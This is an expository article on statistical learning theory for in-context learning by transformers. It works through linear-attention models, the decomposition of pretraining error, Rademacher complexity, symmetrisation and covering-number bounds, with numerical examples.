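# Generalisation bounds for in-context learning by transformers: covering numbers, Rademacher complexity and the Dudley entropy integral

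## In-context prediction and the gap between training and test risk

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of vectors (tokens) and updates them layer by layer, with each token's new value depending on the others. Large language models are transformers, and they can often predict the answer to a query from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. One way to study how well such a model will do on prompts it never trained on is to use generalisation bounds from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of inference from finite samples. These bounds are upper limits on the difference between a model's average loss on its training data and its expected loss on fresh data.

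In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on only small, artificial prediction problems. Most of the theory uses this setting rather than natural language, because nobody can write down the distribution of tasks in web text.

### Tasks and prompts

The standard example is linear regression. A *task* is a vector $w$ in $d$ dimensions, with independent standard Gaussian entries. Inputs $x$ are Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Lambda$, and labels follow $y = \langle w, x\rangle + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. A *prompt* is a sequence

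$$P = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n, x_{\text{query}})$$

from a single task, and the model has to predict $y_{\text{query}}$. The next prompt has a new $w$. Storing any particular $w$ in the weights is therefore nearly useless. What pretraining can usefully store is a procedure for getting from $n$ examples to a prediction.

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type model with 9.5 million weights, using $d = 20$ and no noise. They used 64 fresh prompts at each of 500,000 steps, so $T = 32$ million tasks. On new tasks, the model's squared error, divided by $d$, was 0.02 with 20 examples in the prompt and 0.0006 with 40. Least squares recovers $w$ exactly from 20 noiseless examples. Memory of old tasks can't explain errors this small, because the closest of the 32 million training vectors would still give an error of about 0.2.

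Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the general version in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*. A task is any probability distribution over input and label pairs, and each task is drawn at random from a distribution over tasks. Ordinary supervised learning fixes one task and looks for one function of $x$. Multi-task learning usually fits a shared representation and a separate output function for each task. In-context learning uses a single function for all tasks, which takes examples from the current task as one of its arguments.

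### Attention, and a one-layer model simple enough to solve

Write the tokens as vectors $h_1, h_2, \dots$ of width $D$. A softmax attention step with $H$ heads updates each token by

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \sum_{a=1}^{H}\sum_i \alpha^{a}_{ji}\, V_a h_i, \qquad \alpha^{a}_{ji} = \frac{\exp\langle Q_a h_j, K_a h_i\rangle}{\sum_s \exp\langle Q_a h_j, K_a h_s\rangle}.$$

The matrices $Q_a$, $K_a$ and $V_a$ are trainable. The coefficients $\alpha$ are positive and sum to one over $i$, so each head adds a weighted average of the transformed tokens, with more weight on tokens whose key $K_a h_i$ aligns with the query $Q_a h_j$. Practical versions also rescale the inner product. A small feedforward network then acts on each token separately: $h_j \leftarrow h_j + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h_j)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. These two steps form one layer. A transformer stacks $L$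 layers and takes its prediction from the final query token. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) replace the softmax with a ReLU divided by the sequence length, for technical convenience. The *transformer class* $\mathcal F$ is the set of all functions that one architecture can compute with weights from an allowed set, such as all weights with norm below some bound.

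Even one softmax layer is awkward to analyse exactly. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, simplify it as follows. Each example becomes one token $(x_k, y_k)$, and the query becomes $(x_{\text{query}}, 0)$, with a zero where the label should be. They drop the softmax, so the coefficient on token $i$ is just an inner product, and divide by $n$. The prediction is the last coordinate of the query token. Let $V$ pick out the label and let the product of the query and key matrices act on the inputs through a $d \times d$ matrix $\Gamma$. The query's own term vanishes because its label slot is zero, which leaves

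$$f_\Gamma(P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} y_k\, x_k^\top\, \Gamma\, x_{\text{query}}.$$

One step of gradient descent can produce the same predictor. If we fit a linear model $v$ to the prompt's examples by minimising $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_k (\langle v, x_k\rangle - y_k)^2$, starting at $v = 0$, the initial gradient is $-\frac1n\sum_k y_k x_k$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives $v = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_k y_k x_k$. The prediction $\langle v, x_{\text{query}}\rangle$ is then $f_\Gamma$ with $\Gamma = \eta I$. A general $\Gamma$ amounts to a step size that differs by direction.

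Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, constructed attention weights that carry out one step of gradient descent and found that a trained linear layer gave almost the same predictions. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that for standard Gaussian inputs the one-layer model with the lowest pretraining loss implements a single step. When $\Lambda$ is not the identity, a plain step does badly because $\frac1n\sum_k y_k x_k$ approaches $\Lambda w$ rather than $w$, and only $\Gamma \approx \Lambda^{-1}$ corrects this. Pretraining therefore has to find $\Gamma$, while the prompt supplies the information about $w$.

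This toy model is closer to real transformers than it looks. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) relates the training of a softmax layer on long prompts to that of a linear layer. However, the model still has only one layer, and most bounds in the literature are for much larger function classes.

### Three random draws and two risks

A fresh prompt involves three random draws: the task $w$, then the $n$ examples given the task, then the query and its label. The *population risk* of a predictor $f$ averages its loss $\ell$ over all three:

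$$R(f) = \mathbb E_{w}\;\mathbb E_{(x_k,y_k)_{k\le n}}\;\mathbb E_{(x_{\text{query}},\,y_{\text{query}})}\;\ell\big(f(P),\, y_{\text{query}}\big).$$

Nobody can compute this without knowing the distributions. Training has access to $T$ prompts with their answers, one prompt per task, and to the *empirical risk*

$$\hat R(f) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(f(P^{(t)}),\, y^{(t)}_{\text{query}}\big).$$

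An *empirical risk minimiser* $\hat f$ is a member of $\mathcal F$ with the smallest $\hat R$. Its *generalisation gap* is $R(\hat f) - \hat R(\hat f)$, and its *excess risk* is $R(\hat f) - \inf_{f\in\mathcal F} R(f)$. In practice, training uses gradient descent, which may not reach $\hat f$, though much of the theory assumes that it does.

A small gap between training and test risk does not guarantee a good model, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) point out for learning in general in *Statistical Learning Theory*. A predictor that always outputs zero has a gap close to zero but is useless. Excess risk is a more demanding measure, but it too is relative, because it compares the model only with the best predictor in its class.

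### Where the error comes from

With squared loss, no predictor gets below $\sigma^2$, the noise in the query label. Everything above that splits into three parts:

$$R(\hat f) - \sigma^2 = \underbrace{R(f_{\text{Bayes}}) - \sigma^2}_{\text{in-context error}} + \underbrace{\inf_{\mathcal F} R - R(f_{\text{Bayes}})}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - \inf_{\mathcal F} R}_{\text{pretraining error}}.$$

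Here $f_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the best possible predictor given $n$ examples and full knowledge of the distributions. *In-context error* comes from having only $n$ examples. *Approximation error* arises when the class cannot represent $f_{\text{Bayes}}$. *Pretraining error* comes from having only $T$ tasks, and in this split it equals the excess risk.

For linear tasks all three are open to calculation. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, note that $f_{\text{Bayes}}$ is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), and they solve the linear-attention model exactly. With $\Lambda = I$ their formulas reduce to

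$$\Gamma^* = \frac{n}{n+d+1+\sigma^2}\, I, \qquad \inf_\Gamma R(f_\Gamma) - \sigma^2 = \frac{d\,(d+1+\sigma^2)}{n+d+1+\sigma^2}.$$

With $d = 20$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $n = 40$, always predicting zero has an excess risk (risk above the noise) of 20. The best linear-attention model has an excess risk of 440/62, or about 7.1. Ordinary least squares has $d\sigma^2/(n-d-1) = 20/19$, or about 1.05, and ridge regression can only improve on it. So at least 6 of the 7.1 is approximation error, because one gradient step is a crude way to solve a well-determined regression. Wu and colleagues prove that the one-layer model matches ridge regression up to constant factors, but they assume that the signal is at most comparable to the noise, and in this example the signal variance is 20 times the noise variance.

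As the number of pretraining tasks $T$ grows without limit, only the pretraining error disappears. More tasks reduce the error in selecting a procedure, but the $n$ examples in the prompt are still the only data on a new function. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) formalises this distinction.

If $n$ grows instead, in both training and test prompts, the in-context error goes to zero. The approximation error also goes to zero in this example, because $\Gamma^*$ tends to $\Lambda^{-1}$ and the model recovers $w$. This depends on the tasks and the predictor both being linear. If the true functions were nonlinear, linear attention would at best reach the error of the best linear fit, however large $n$ and $T$ became.

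The pretraining error, however, remains even with an infinite context. With $n = \infty$, the model's output is $w^\top\Lambda\Gamma x_{\text{query}}$, and finding $\Gamma$ from $T$ noisy query labels is a linear regression with $d^2$ unknown coefficients and $T$ observations. This suggests an error of order $d^2/T$, which matches the worst case of Wu and colleagues' bound up to logarithmic factors and the scale of the labels.

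Lengthening the prompts only at test time does not eliminate the error. Zhang and colleagues train with infinitely many tasks on prompts of length $n$, test on prompts of length $m$, and find an error of order $1/m + 1/n^2$. The second term remains even when $m$ is infinite, because $\Gamma^*$ depends on $n$. With $n = 40$, $d = 20$ and no noise, the trained model multiplies its answer by 40/61. This shrinkage is reasonable for 40 examples, but it remains in the weights when the examples become unlimited, leaving about 12% of the signal's variance as error.

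Papers differ in how they group these terms. Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, count the in-context error as part of the smallest risk attainable in the class. This is reasonable because even the best member of $\mathcal F$ receives only $n$ examples. They also measure error against the noiseless function, which removes $\sigma^2$ from the risk.

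### Old tasks and new tasks

"Fresh data" is ambiguous when data come in tasks. Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, separate two meanings. *Multitask risk* is the expected loss on new examples and queries from the same $T$ training tasks:

$$R_{\text{multi}}(f) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb E\big[\ell(f(P), y_{\text{query}})\,\big|\, w = w_t\big].$$

*Transfer risk* is the expected loss on a newly drawn task. When all tasks come from one fixed distribution, it is the population risk $R$ defined above.

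Multitask risk and transfer risk can differ greatly. Suppose there is one training task ($T = 1$) and the predictor ignores its prompt and always answers $\langle w_1, x_{\text{query}}\rangle$. With $\Lambda = I$, its multitask risk is $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible value, but its transfer risk is about $2d + \sigma^2$, worse than the $d + \sigma^2$ of always answering zero. More prompts from task 1 would never reveal the problem. In discussing their bounds, Li and colleagues similarly note that the difference between the two risks shrinks as $T$ grows, but that more examples or more prompts per task typically do not reduce it.

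A trained transformer need not behave like the memoriser. Garg and colleagues also trained the model on prompts that used only 10,000 distinct vectors $w$. On new tasks, predicting with the best of those vectors would give an error of about 0.5, but the model came close to its earlier accuracy.

### A whole prompt as one data point

Classical learning theory assumes independent samples, but the examples inside a prompt share $w$, so they are not independent when the task is random. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the whole prompt as one sample. They combine everything random about it (the task, the inputs, the noise in the example labels and the query input) into one object $z$, with $y_{\text{query}}$ as its label. The true function is $z \mapsto \langle w, x_{\text{query}}\rangle$. A transformer is also a function of $z$, but it uses only the part of $z$ visible in the prompt.

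Each prompt has its own independently drawn task, so the pairs $(z^{(t)}, y^{(t)}_{\text{query}})$ are independent and identically distributed. The problem is therefore ordinary supervised regression, and any theorem about supervised learning applies with $T$ as the sample size and $\mathcal F$ as the model class.

The reduction treats each prompt as one sample, so $n$ no longer counts as data for pretraining and only sets the size of the input. A thousand prompts are a thousand samples whether each holds five examples or five thousand. The predictions within a prompt depend on one another, so they don't count as independent samples even when the loss covers every position, as it does for Garg and colleagues. The reduction also needs one prompt per task, because two prompts with the same $w$ are not independent samples from the distribution over tasks.

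### Why one fixed predictor is not enough

Fix a predictor $f$ before looking at any data, and suppose its loss lies between 0 and $B$. (Gaussian labels break this, so Kim and colleagues clip the model's output and assume bounded noise.) Its losses on the $T$ training prompts are independent with mean $R(f)$, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded independent variables, gives

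$$\Pr\big(R(f) - \hat R(f) > s\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2Ts^2}{B^2}\right).$$

The size of the model appears nowhere. It would be pleasant to put $\hat f$ in the place of $f$ and stop here.

That step is invalid because $\hat f$ depends on the same prompts. If 1,000 predictors each answer 10 yes-or-no training questions by coin flip, any one of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 62%. The empirical risk minimiser is whichever predictor scored best, so in that case its empirical risk is zero and its true risk is one half, even though Hoeffding's inequality holds for each predictor separately.

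The excess risk shows where the trouble sits. If $f^*$ has the smallest population risk in $\mathcal F$, then

$$R(\hat f) - R(f^*) = \big[R(\hat f) - \hat R(\hat f)\big] + \big[\hat R(\hat f) - \hat R(f^*)\big] + \big[\hat R(f^*) - R(f^*)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero, since $\hat f$ minimises $\hat R$. The last bracket involves $f^*$, which doesn't depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds it. Only the first bracket, the generalisation gap of $\hat f$, needs a different argument, because $\hat f$ is chosen using the sample.

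One solution is to test on a second, independent set of prompts, because the inequality does hold for a trained predictor on data that played no part in training (*Introduction to Machine Learning*, 2024). Fresh prompts are easy to generate for artificial tasks, so measuring is the better way to find the risk of a single trained model. A bound is useful because it relates the gap to $T$, $n$ and the architecture before any training.

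For that, the usual route is *uniform convergence*: bound the gap for every function in the class at once,

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(R(f) - \hat R(f)\big),$$

and the result covers $\hat f$ whichever member it turns out to be. If the class has $M$ members, the probability that any of them exceeds $s$ is at most $M$ times the Hoeffding bound. Setting that equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

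$$R(f) - \hat R(f) \le B\sqrt{\frac{\log M + \log(1/\delta)}{2T}} \quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F.$$

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) attributes the term $\log M$ to having to learn which of $M$ predictors is best. The term adds little to the bound at first. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is $0.015B$ for a single predictor and $0.030B$ for a million.

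A transformer class has infinitely many members, so $\log M$ is infinite. Counting only the weight settings that a computer can store makes $\log M$ finite, but the bound is still vacuous. The model of Garg and colleagues has 9.5 million weights, so at 32 bits each, $\log M$ is about 210 million. With their 32 million tasks, counting each prompt once, the bound is roughly $1.8B$, which exceeds the largest value the loss can take. The count is also much larger than it needs to be, because very many of those weight settings compute almost the same function.

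## Rademacher complexity and covering numbers

Rademacher complexity and covering numbers are better measures of the size of a transformer class than a count of its weight settings. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random noise on the training prompts, and it bounds the generalisation gap directly. A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Rademacher complexity is rarely computable by hand for neural networks, so most papers bound it using covering numbers.

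### Fitting random signs

Write $u_t = (P^{(t)}, y^{(t)}_{\text{query}})$ for a training prompt with its answer, and let $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_T$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. The *empirical Rademacher complexity* of a class $\mathcal G$ of real-valued functions is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}(\mathcal G) = \mathbb E_{\xi}\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t\, g(u_t).$$

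The prompts stay fixed and only the signs are random. The *expected Rademacher complexity* $\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal G)$ is the average of this quantity over random draws of the $T$ prompts. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (Shen, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for transformers, with one sign per training prompt regardless of how many examples the prompt contains.

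For the two constant functions $+1$ and $-1$ on two points, there are four equally likely sign patterns. If both signs are positive, the function $+1$ scores 1. If both are negative, the function $-1$ scores 1. If the signs differ, both functions score 0. The best scores for the four patterns are therefore 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average $1/2$.

On $T$ points the same class has complexity at most $1/\sqrt T$, which is 0.01 for $T = 10{,}000$. A class with a single function has complexity zero, because its positive and negative scores average to zero. A class that can produce every pattern of $\pm1$ values on the sample has complexity 1, however large $T$ is. Such a class can fit any labels, so a good fit to the training data is not evidence that it will predict well on new data.

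Some authors put an absolute value around the sum. The class containing only the constant function $+1$ then has complexity $1/2$ on two points instead of zero. The difference is mostly harmless but changes some constants below.

### From random signs to the generalisation gap

Let $\mathcal G$ be the loss class, meaning the functions $g(u) = \ell(f(P), y_{\text{query}})$ for $f$ in the transformer class $\mathcal F$. Then $R(f)$ is the expectation of $g$, and $\hat R(f)$ is its average over the training prompts. The central result is

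$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(R(f)-\hat R(f)\big)\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal G).$$

The proof is known as symmetrisation, and this version follows Rakhlin (2024), in *Mathematical Statistics*.

First, imagine a second sample $u'_1,\dots,u'_T$ from the same distribution. Nobody has to collect it. The population risk equals the expected average loss on this second sample, and the supremum of an expectation is at most the expectation of the supremum, so

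$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{f}\big(R(f)-\hat R(f)\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\sup_{g}\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big(g(u'_t)-g(u_t)\big).$$

Next, swap $u_t$ and $u'_t$ for some $t$. Both come from the same distribution, independently of everything else, so the right-hand side keeps its value. But the swap flips the sign of the $t$-th term. We can therefore multiply each term by any sign we like, and in particular by a random one:

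$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{g}\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\xi_t\big(g(u'_t)-g(u_t)\big).$$

Finally, the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. The part with $g(u'_t)$ is a Rademacher complexity, and so is the part with $-g(u_t)$, because $-\xi_t$ is also a random sign. Adding the two parts gives the factor of two.

The proof requires one prompt per task because it swaps prompts between the two samples individually. If prompts 1 and 2 always shared a task, swapping only prompt 1 with its counterpart would give them different tasks, which cannot happen under the original distribution. The proof would then have to swap all of a task's prompts together, with one random sign per task.

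The bound from this argument is nearly tight. Rakhlin also proves a converse, which states that, with absolute values on both sides, the Rademacher complexity is at most twice the expected largest gap plus $\sup_g|\mathbb E g|/\sqrt T$. So if the complexity of a class is large, some function in it has a large gap on a typical sample. Training might never find that function, but uniform convergence cannot account for this.

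### A bound that holds with high probability

The result so far concerns an average over samples, whereas anyone training a model has only one sample. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $B$. Replacing one training prompt changes one of the $T$ losses by at most $B$, so it changes the largest gap by at most $B/T$. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to any function of independent variables that is insensitive to each one in this way. It gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

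$$R(f)-\hat R(f)\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal G)+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2T}}\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F.$$

The second term equals the bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one predictor fixed in advance, so the first term is the entire increase in the bound from choosing $f$ after seeing the data.

The expected complexity $\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal G)$ depends on the unknown distribution of prompts, but the empirical complexity $\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}(\mathcal G)$ depends only on the sample. The empirical complexity also changes by at most $B/T$ when one prompt changes, so we can apply McDiarmid's inequality a second time and use it in place of the expected complexity. This increases the deviation term to $3B\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2T)}$. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) used such data-dependent estimates in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* to bound the risk of decision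 trees, neural networks and support vector machines.

These short proofs omit some technicalities. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) wrote out the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One difficulty was that the supremum over an uncountable class need not be a random variable. They solved this by assuming that the functions are bounded and vary continuously with their parameters, so that a countable set of parameter values gives the same supremum. Softmax attention and ReLU layers are continuous in their weights, so transformers with bounded losses meet these conditions.

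### Removing the loss

The bound involves the complexity of the loss class, while architecture determines the complexity of $\mathcal F$ itself. The *contraction lemma* connects them. Suppose that for every label $y$ the loss is $K$-Lipschitz in the prediction, meaning that $|\ell(a,y)-\ell(a',y)|\le K|a-a'|$. Then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}(\mathcal G)\le K\,\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}(\mathcal F).$$

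The proof replaces the loss one prompt at a time. Fix all signs except $\xi_1$, and average over its two values. This gives half the supremum over pairs $f, f'$ of

$$\ell(f(P^{(1)}),y^{(1)})-\ell(f'(P^{(1)}),y^{(1)})+\text{the remaining terms of } f \text{ and } f'.$$

The Lipschitz condition bounds the difference of losses by $K|f(P^{(1)})-f'(P^{(1)})|$. Swapping $f$ and $f'$ doesn't change the remaining terms, and one of the two orders makes $f(P^{(1)})-f'(P^{(1)})$ nonnegative, so the supremum is the same without the absolute value. This leaves the same expression with $Kf$ in place of the loss on prompt 1. Repeating this for the other prompts proves the lemma. For the definition with absolute values, *Rademacher process* (Hsu, 2020) gives the constant as $2K$ and requires the loss to vanish at a prediction of zero. Subtracting a fixed function of the label from the loss satisfies this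 requirement but adds a small extra term.

Squared loss satisfies the condition only on a bounded range. If predictions and labels both lie in $[-b,b]$, then

$$|(a-y)^2-(a'-y)^2| = |a-a'|\,|a+a'-2y|\le 4b\,|a-a'|,$$

so $K=4b$. With Gaussian noise the label can be arbitrarily large. The slope $2|a-y|$ then has no upper limit, and no finite $K$ works. McDiarmid's inequality fails as well, because one extreme label can move the empirical risk by any amount.

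Shen and colleagues deal with part of this by separating out the noise in the query label. Write $y_{\text{query}} = f^*(x_{\text{query}})+\epsilon$, where $f^*$ is the task's true function, and expand the square:

$$(f(P)-y_{\text{query}})^2=(f(P)-f^*(x_{\text{query}}))^2-2\epsilon\,(f(P)-f^*(x_{\text{query}}))+\epsilon^2.$$

For bounded $f$ and $f^*$ the first term is bounded, so the usual argument applies. The last term is the same for every predictor. In the middle term the noise multiplies $f(P)$ as a random sign would, which leads to a *Gaussian complexity*, defined like the Rademacher complexity but with Gaussian variables in place of the signs. Shen and colleagues bound it by an expression similar to the Rademacher term, with an extra factor of $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. To handle the noise that also appears in the prompt's example labels, they truncate the network's inputs and outputs.

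Even for bounded data, this route gives a slow rate. Rakhlin notes that it cannot give a rate faster than $1/\sqrt T$, while least squares with a fixed number of coefficients has an error of order $1/T$. The pretraining error in the linear-attention model was of order $d^2/T$, so a bound that falls as $1/\sqrt T$ will be far too pessimistic for large $T$.

### The linear-attention predictor by hand

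For the one-layer model $f_\Gamma(P)=\frac1n\sum_k y_k x_k^\top\Gamma x_{\text{query}}$, the Rademacher complexity needs no covers. The output is linear in $\Gamma$. It equals the sum of the entrywise products of $\Gamma$ and

$$M=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n y_kx_k\Big)x_{\text{query}}^\top.$$

Restrict the weights to $\|\Gamma\|_F\le r$, where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The matrix that correlates best with the signs points in the direction of $\sum_t\xi_tM_t$, so

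$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}(\mathcal F)=\frac rT\,\mathbb E_\xi\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^T\xi_tM_t\Big\|_F\le\frac rT\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^T\|M_t\|_F^2}.$$

The last step holds because the products $\xi_s\xi_t$ average to zero for $s\neq t$. Sonoda and colleagues include this standard calculation for linear predictors among their machine-checked examples. If every $\|M_t\|_F$ is at most $m$, the complexity is at most $rm/\sqrt T$, which does not depend explicitly on the number of trainable parameters, $d^2$.

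As an example, let $w$ and the inputs be uniformly random on the unit sphere in $d=20$ dimensions, with $n=40$ noiseless examples, and clip predictions to $[-1,1]$. Clipping is 1-Lipschitz, so the contraction lemma still gives $K=4$. The covariance of the inputs is $I/20$, so the right choice for very long prompts is $\Gamma=20I$. Its Frobenius norm is about 89, so we take $r=90$.

In the worst case $\|M\|_F=1$, and the expected largest gap is at most $2\cdot4\cdot90/\sqrt T$. With 32 million tasks that is about 0.13. The bound is not vacuous, since the loss can reach 4, but it is no use either: always predicting zero has a risk of only $1/d=0.05$. The actual matrices $M$ are much smaller than the worst case, however. Their root-mean-square norm is

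$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{nd}+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\frac{1}{d^2}}\approx0.061,$$

which brings the bound down to about 0.008. The factor of 16 comes entirely from using the distribution of the prompts instead of the largest values they could take.

The output of a softmax layer, or of several layers, is no longer linear in the weights, and this calculation has no equally simple counterpart.

### Covers and packings

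An *$\varepsilon$-cover* of a set is a finite collection of its members that has a point within distance $\varepsilon$ of every member of the set. The *covering number* $N(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest $\varepsilon$-cover, and the *metric entropy* is $\log N(\varepsilon)$. For the interval $[0,1]$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a cover, and no four points do, so $N(0.1)=5$.

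An *$\varepsilon$-packing* is a collection whose members all lie more than $\varepsilon$ apart, and the packing number $D(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the largest one. The two numbers bracket each other:

$$D(2\varepsilon)\le N(\varepsilon)\le D(\varepsilon).$$

A largest $\varepsilon$-packing is also an $\varepsilon$-cover, because any uncovered point could be added to the packing. Two points more than $2\varepsilon$ apart cannot both lie within $\varepsilon$ of the same centre, so an $\varepsilon$-cover needs a different centre for each point of a $2\varepsilon$-packing. Constructing a packing, which is often easier than constructing a cover, therefore gives a lower bound on the covering number.

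### Three ways to measure distance

A covering number means little until one says which distance it uses. For a transformer with weights $\theta$ there are three common choices:

| Distance | Definition |
|---|---|
| Between parameters | $\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$ |
| Worst case between functions | $\sup_P \lvert f_\theta(P)-f_{\theta'}(P)\rvert$ over all allowed prompts |
| On the observed sample | $\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_t (f_\theta(P^{(t)})-f_{\theta'}(P^{(t)}))^2}$ |

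Suppose the output is $K$-Lipschitz in the weights, so that moving the weights by $\eta$ moves the output by at most $K\eta$ on every allowed prompt. Closeness in parameters then implies closeness in the worst case, which in turn implies closeness on the sample. The covering numbers follow in the same order:

$$N_{\text{sample}}(\varepsilon)\le N_{\text{worst case}}(\varepsilon)\le N_{\text{parameters}}(\varepsilon/K).$$

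Neither converse holds. If we double an attention head's query matrix and halve its key matrix, every query-key inner product stays the same, so two distant weight settings can compute the same function. Functions can also agree on the whole sample but differ elsewhere. Rakhlin gives the example of threshold functions, which equal 1 up to some point on the line and 0 beyond it. Any two of them differ by 1 somewhere between their thresholds, so for $\varepsilon<1/2$ no finite cover exists in the worst-case distance. But on $T$ observed points, they produce at most $T+1$ different patterns.

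Rademacher complexity requires only distance on the sample, because the random-sign sum involves only the functions' values at the $T$ prompts. The other two distances are convenient but can make the bound larger. Shen and colleagues and *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) both use worst-case covers. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) and *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) instead use the largest difference on the observed inputs.

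### Covering a ball of weights

The basic calculation covers a Euclidean ball of radius $r$ in $p$ dimensions. Choose points in the ball one after another, each more than $\varepsilon$ from all the earlier ones, until no further point fits. The result is a cover by $N$ points. Now place a small ball of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around each point. These small balls do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius $r+\varepsilon/2$. Volume in $p$ dimensions scales as the $p$-th power of the radius, so

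$$N\Big(\frac\varepsilon2\Big)^p\le\Big(r+\frac\varepsilon2\Big)^p,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad N\le\Big(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\Big)^p.$$

Comparing volumes also gives a lower bound of $(r/\varepsilon)^p$ on the covering number, because the total volume of the covering balls must be at least that of the original ball. The metric entropy of the ball therefore lies between $p\log(r/\varepsilon)$ and $p\log(1+2r/\varepsilon)$. It is proportional to the number of parameters but depends only logarithmically on the radius and the tolerance.

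For linear attention the parameters are the $p=d^2$ entries of $\Gamma$. On the unit sphere $\|M\|_F\le1$, so

$$|f_\Gamma(P)-f_{\Gamma'}(P)|\le\|M\|_F\,\|\Gamma-\Gamma'\|_F\le\|\Gamma-\Gamma'\|_F.$$

The Lipschitz constant is 1, so an $\varepsilon$-cover of the ball of matrices is also an $\varepsilon$-cover of the functions. With $d=20$, $r=90$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the metric entropy is at most $400\log(18{,}001)$, or about 3,900. Halving $\varepsilon$ adds at most $400\log2\approx277$ to this bound.

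In general the entropy is at most $p\log(1+2rK/\varepsilon)$. For a deep network $K$ can be enormous, but multiplying it by a thousand adds only about 7 per parameter to this bound. A crude estimate of $K$ is therefore enough. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* derives one for full softmax transformers by tracking the effect of a weight change layer by layer.

The covering number of a linear class can also be bounded using norms instead of a parameter count. Edelman and colleagues quote a classical result that, for linear functions with bounded norms, the entropy on the sample is of order $(rm/\varepsilon)^2$, up to logarithms, where $m$ again bounds the norm of the inputs. This estimate does not depend on $p$, but it grows much faster than the parameter-counting estimate as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. It is therefore larger when $\varepsilon$ is small, but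 smaller when $\varepsilon$ is large or $p$ is very large.

### From a finite class to a cover

Suppose a class has $N$ functions, each with absolute value at most $a$. Let $Z_j$ be the random-sign average $\frac1T\sum_t\xi_tf_j(P^{(t)})$ of the $j$-th function. Each sign contributes little and the signs are independent, so $Z_j$ has tails no heavier than a Gaussian with variance $a^2/T$. In terms of exponentials, $\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda Z_j}\le e^{\lambda^2a^2/(2T)}$ for every $\lambda>0$. The largest of $N$ positive numbers is at most their sum, so by Jensen's inequality

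$$\mathbb E\max_jZ_j\le\frac1\lambda\log\sum_{j=1}^N\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda Z_j}\le\frac{\log N}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda a^2}{2T}.$$

Choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{2T\log N}/a$ makes the two terms equal and gives the *finite-class bound*, often called Massart's lemma:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}(\mathcal F)\le a\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{T}}.$$

For the two constant functions on two points, it gives 0.83, while the true value is $1/2$. For a finite class, adding up the failure probabilities of the $N$ predictors gives a bound on the gap that is half as large, but the Rademacher bound also extends to infinite classes.

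For functions with only two possible values, the classical alternative is the VC dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every pattern of labels. It is a worst case over all possible samples, so it does not reflect how favourable the actual data are. PAC-Bayes bounds control the average risk of a predictor drawn at random from a distribution chosen after training, with a penalty that grows with how far that distribution is from one fixed before training.

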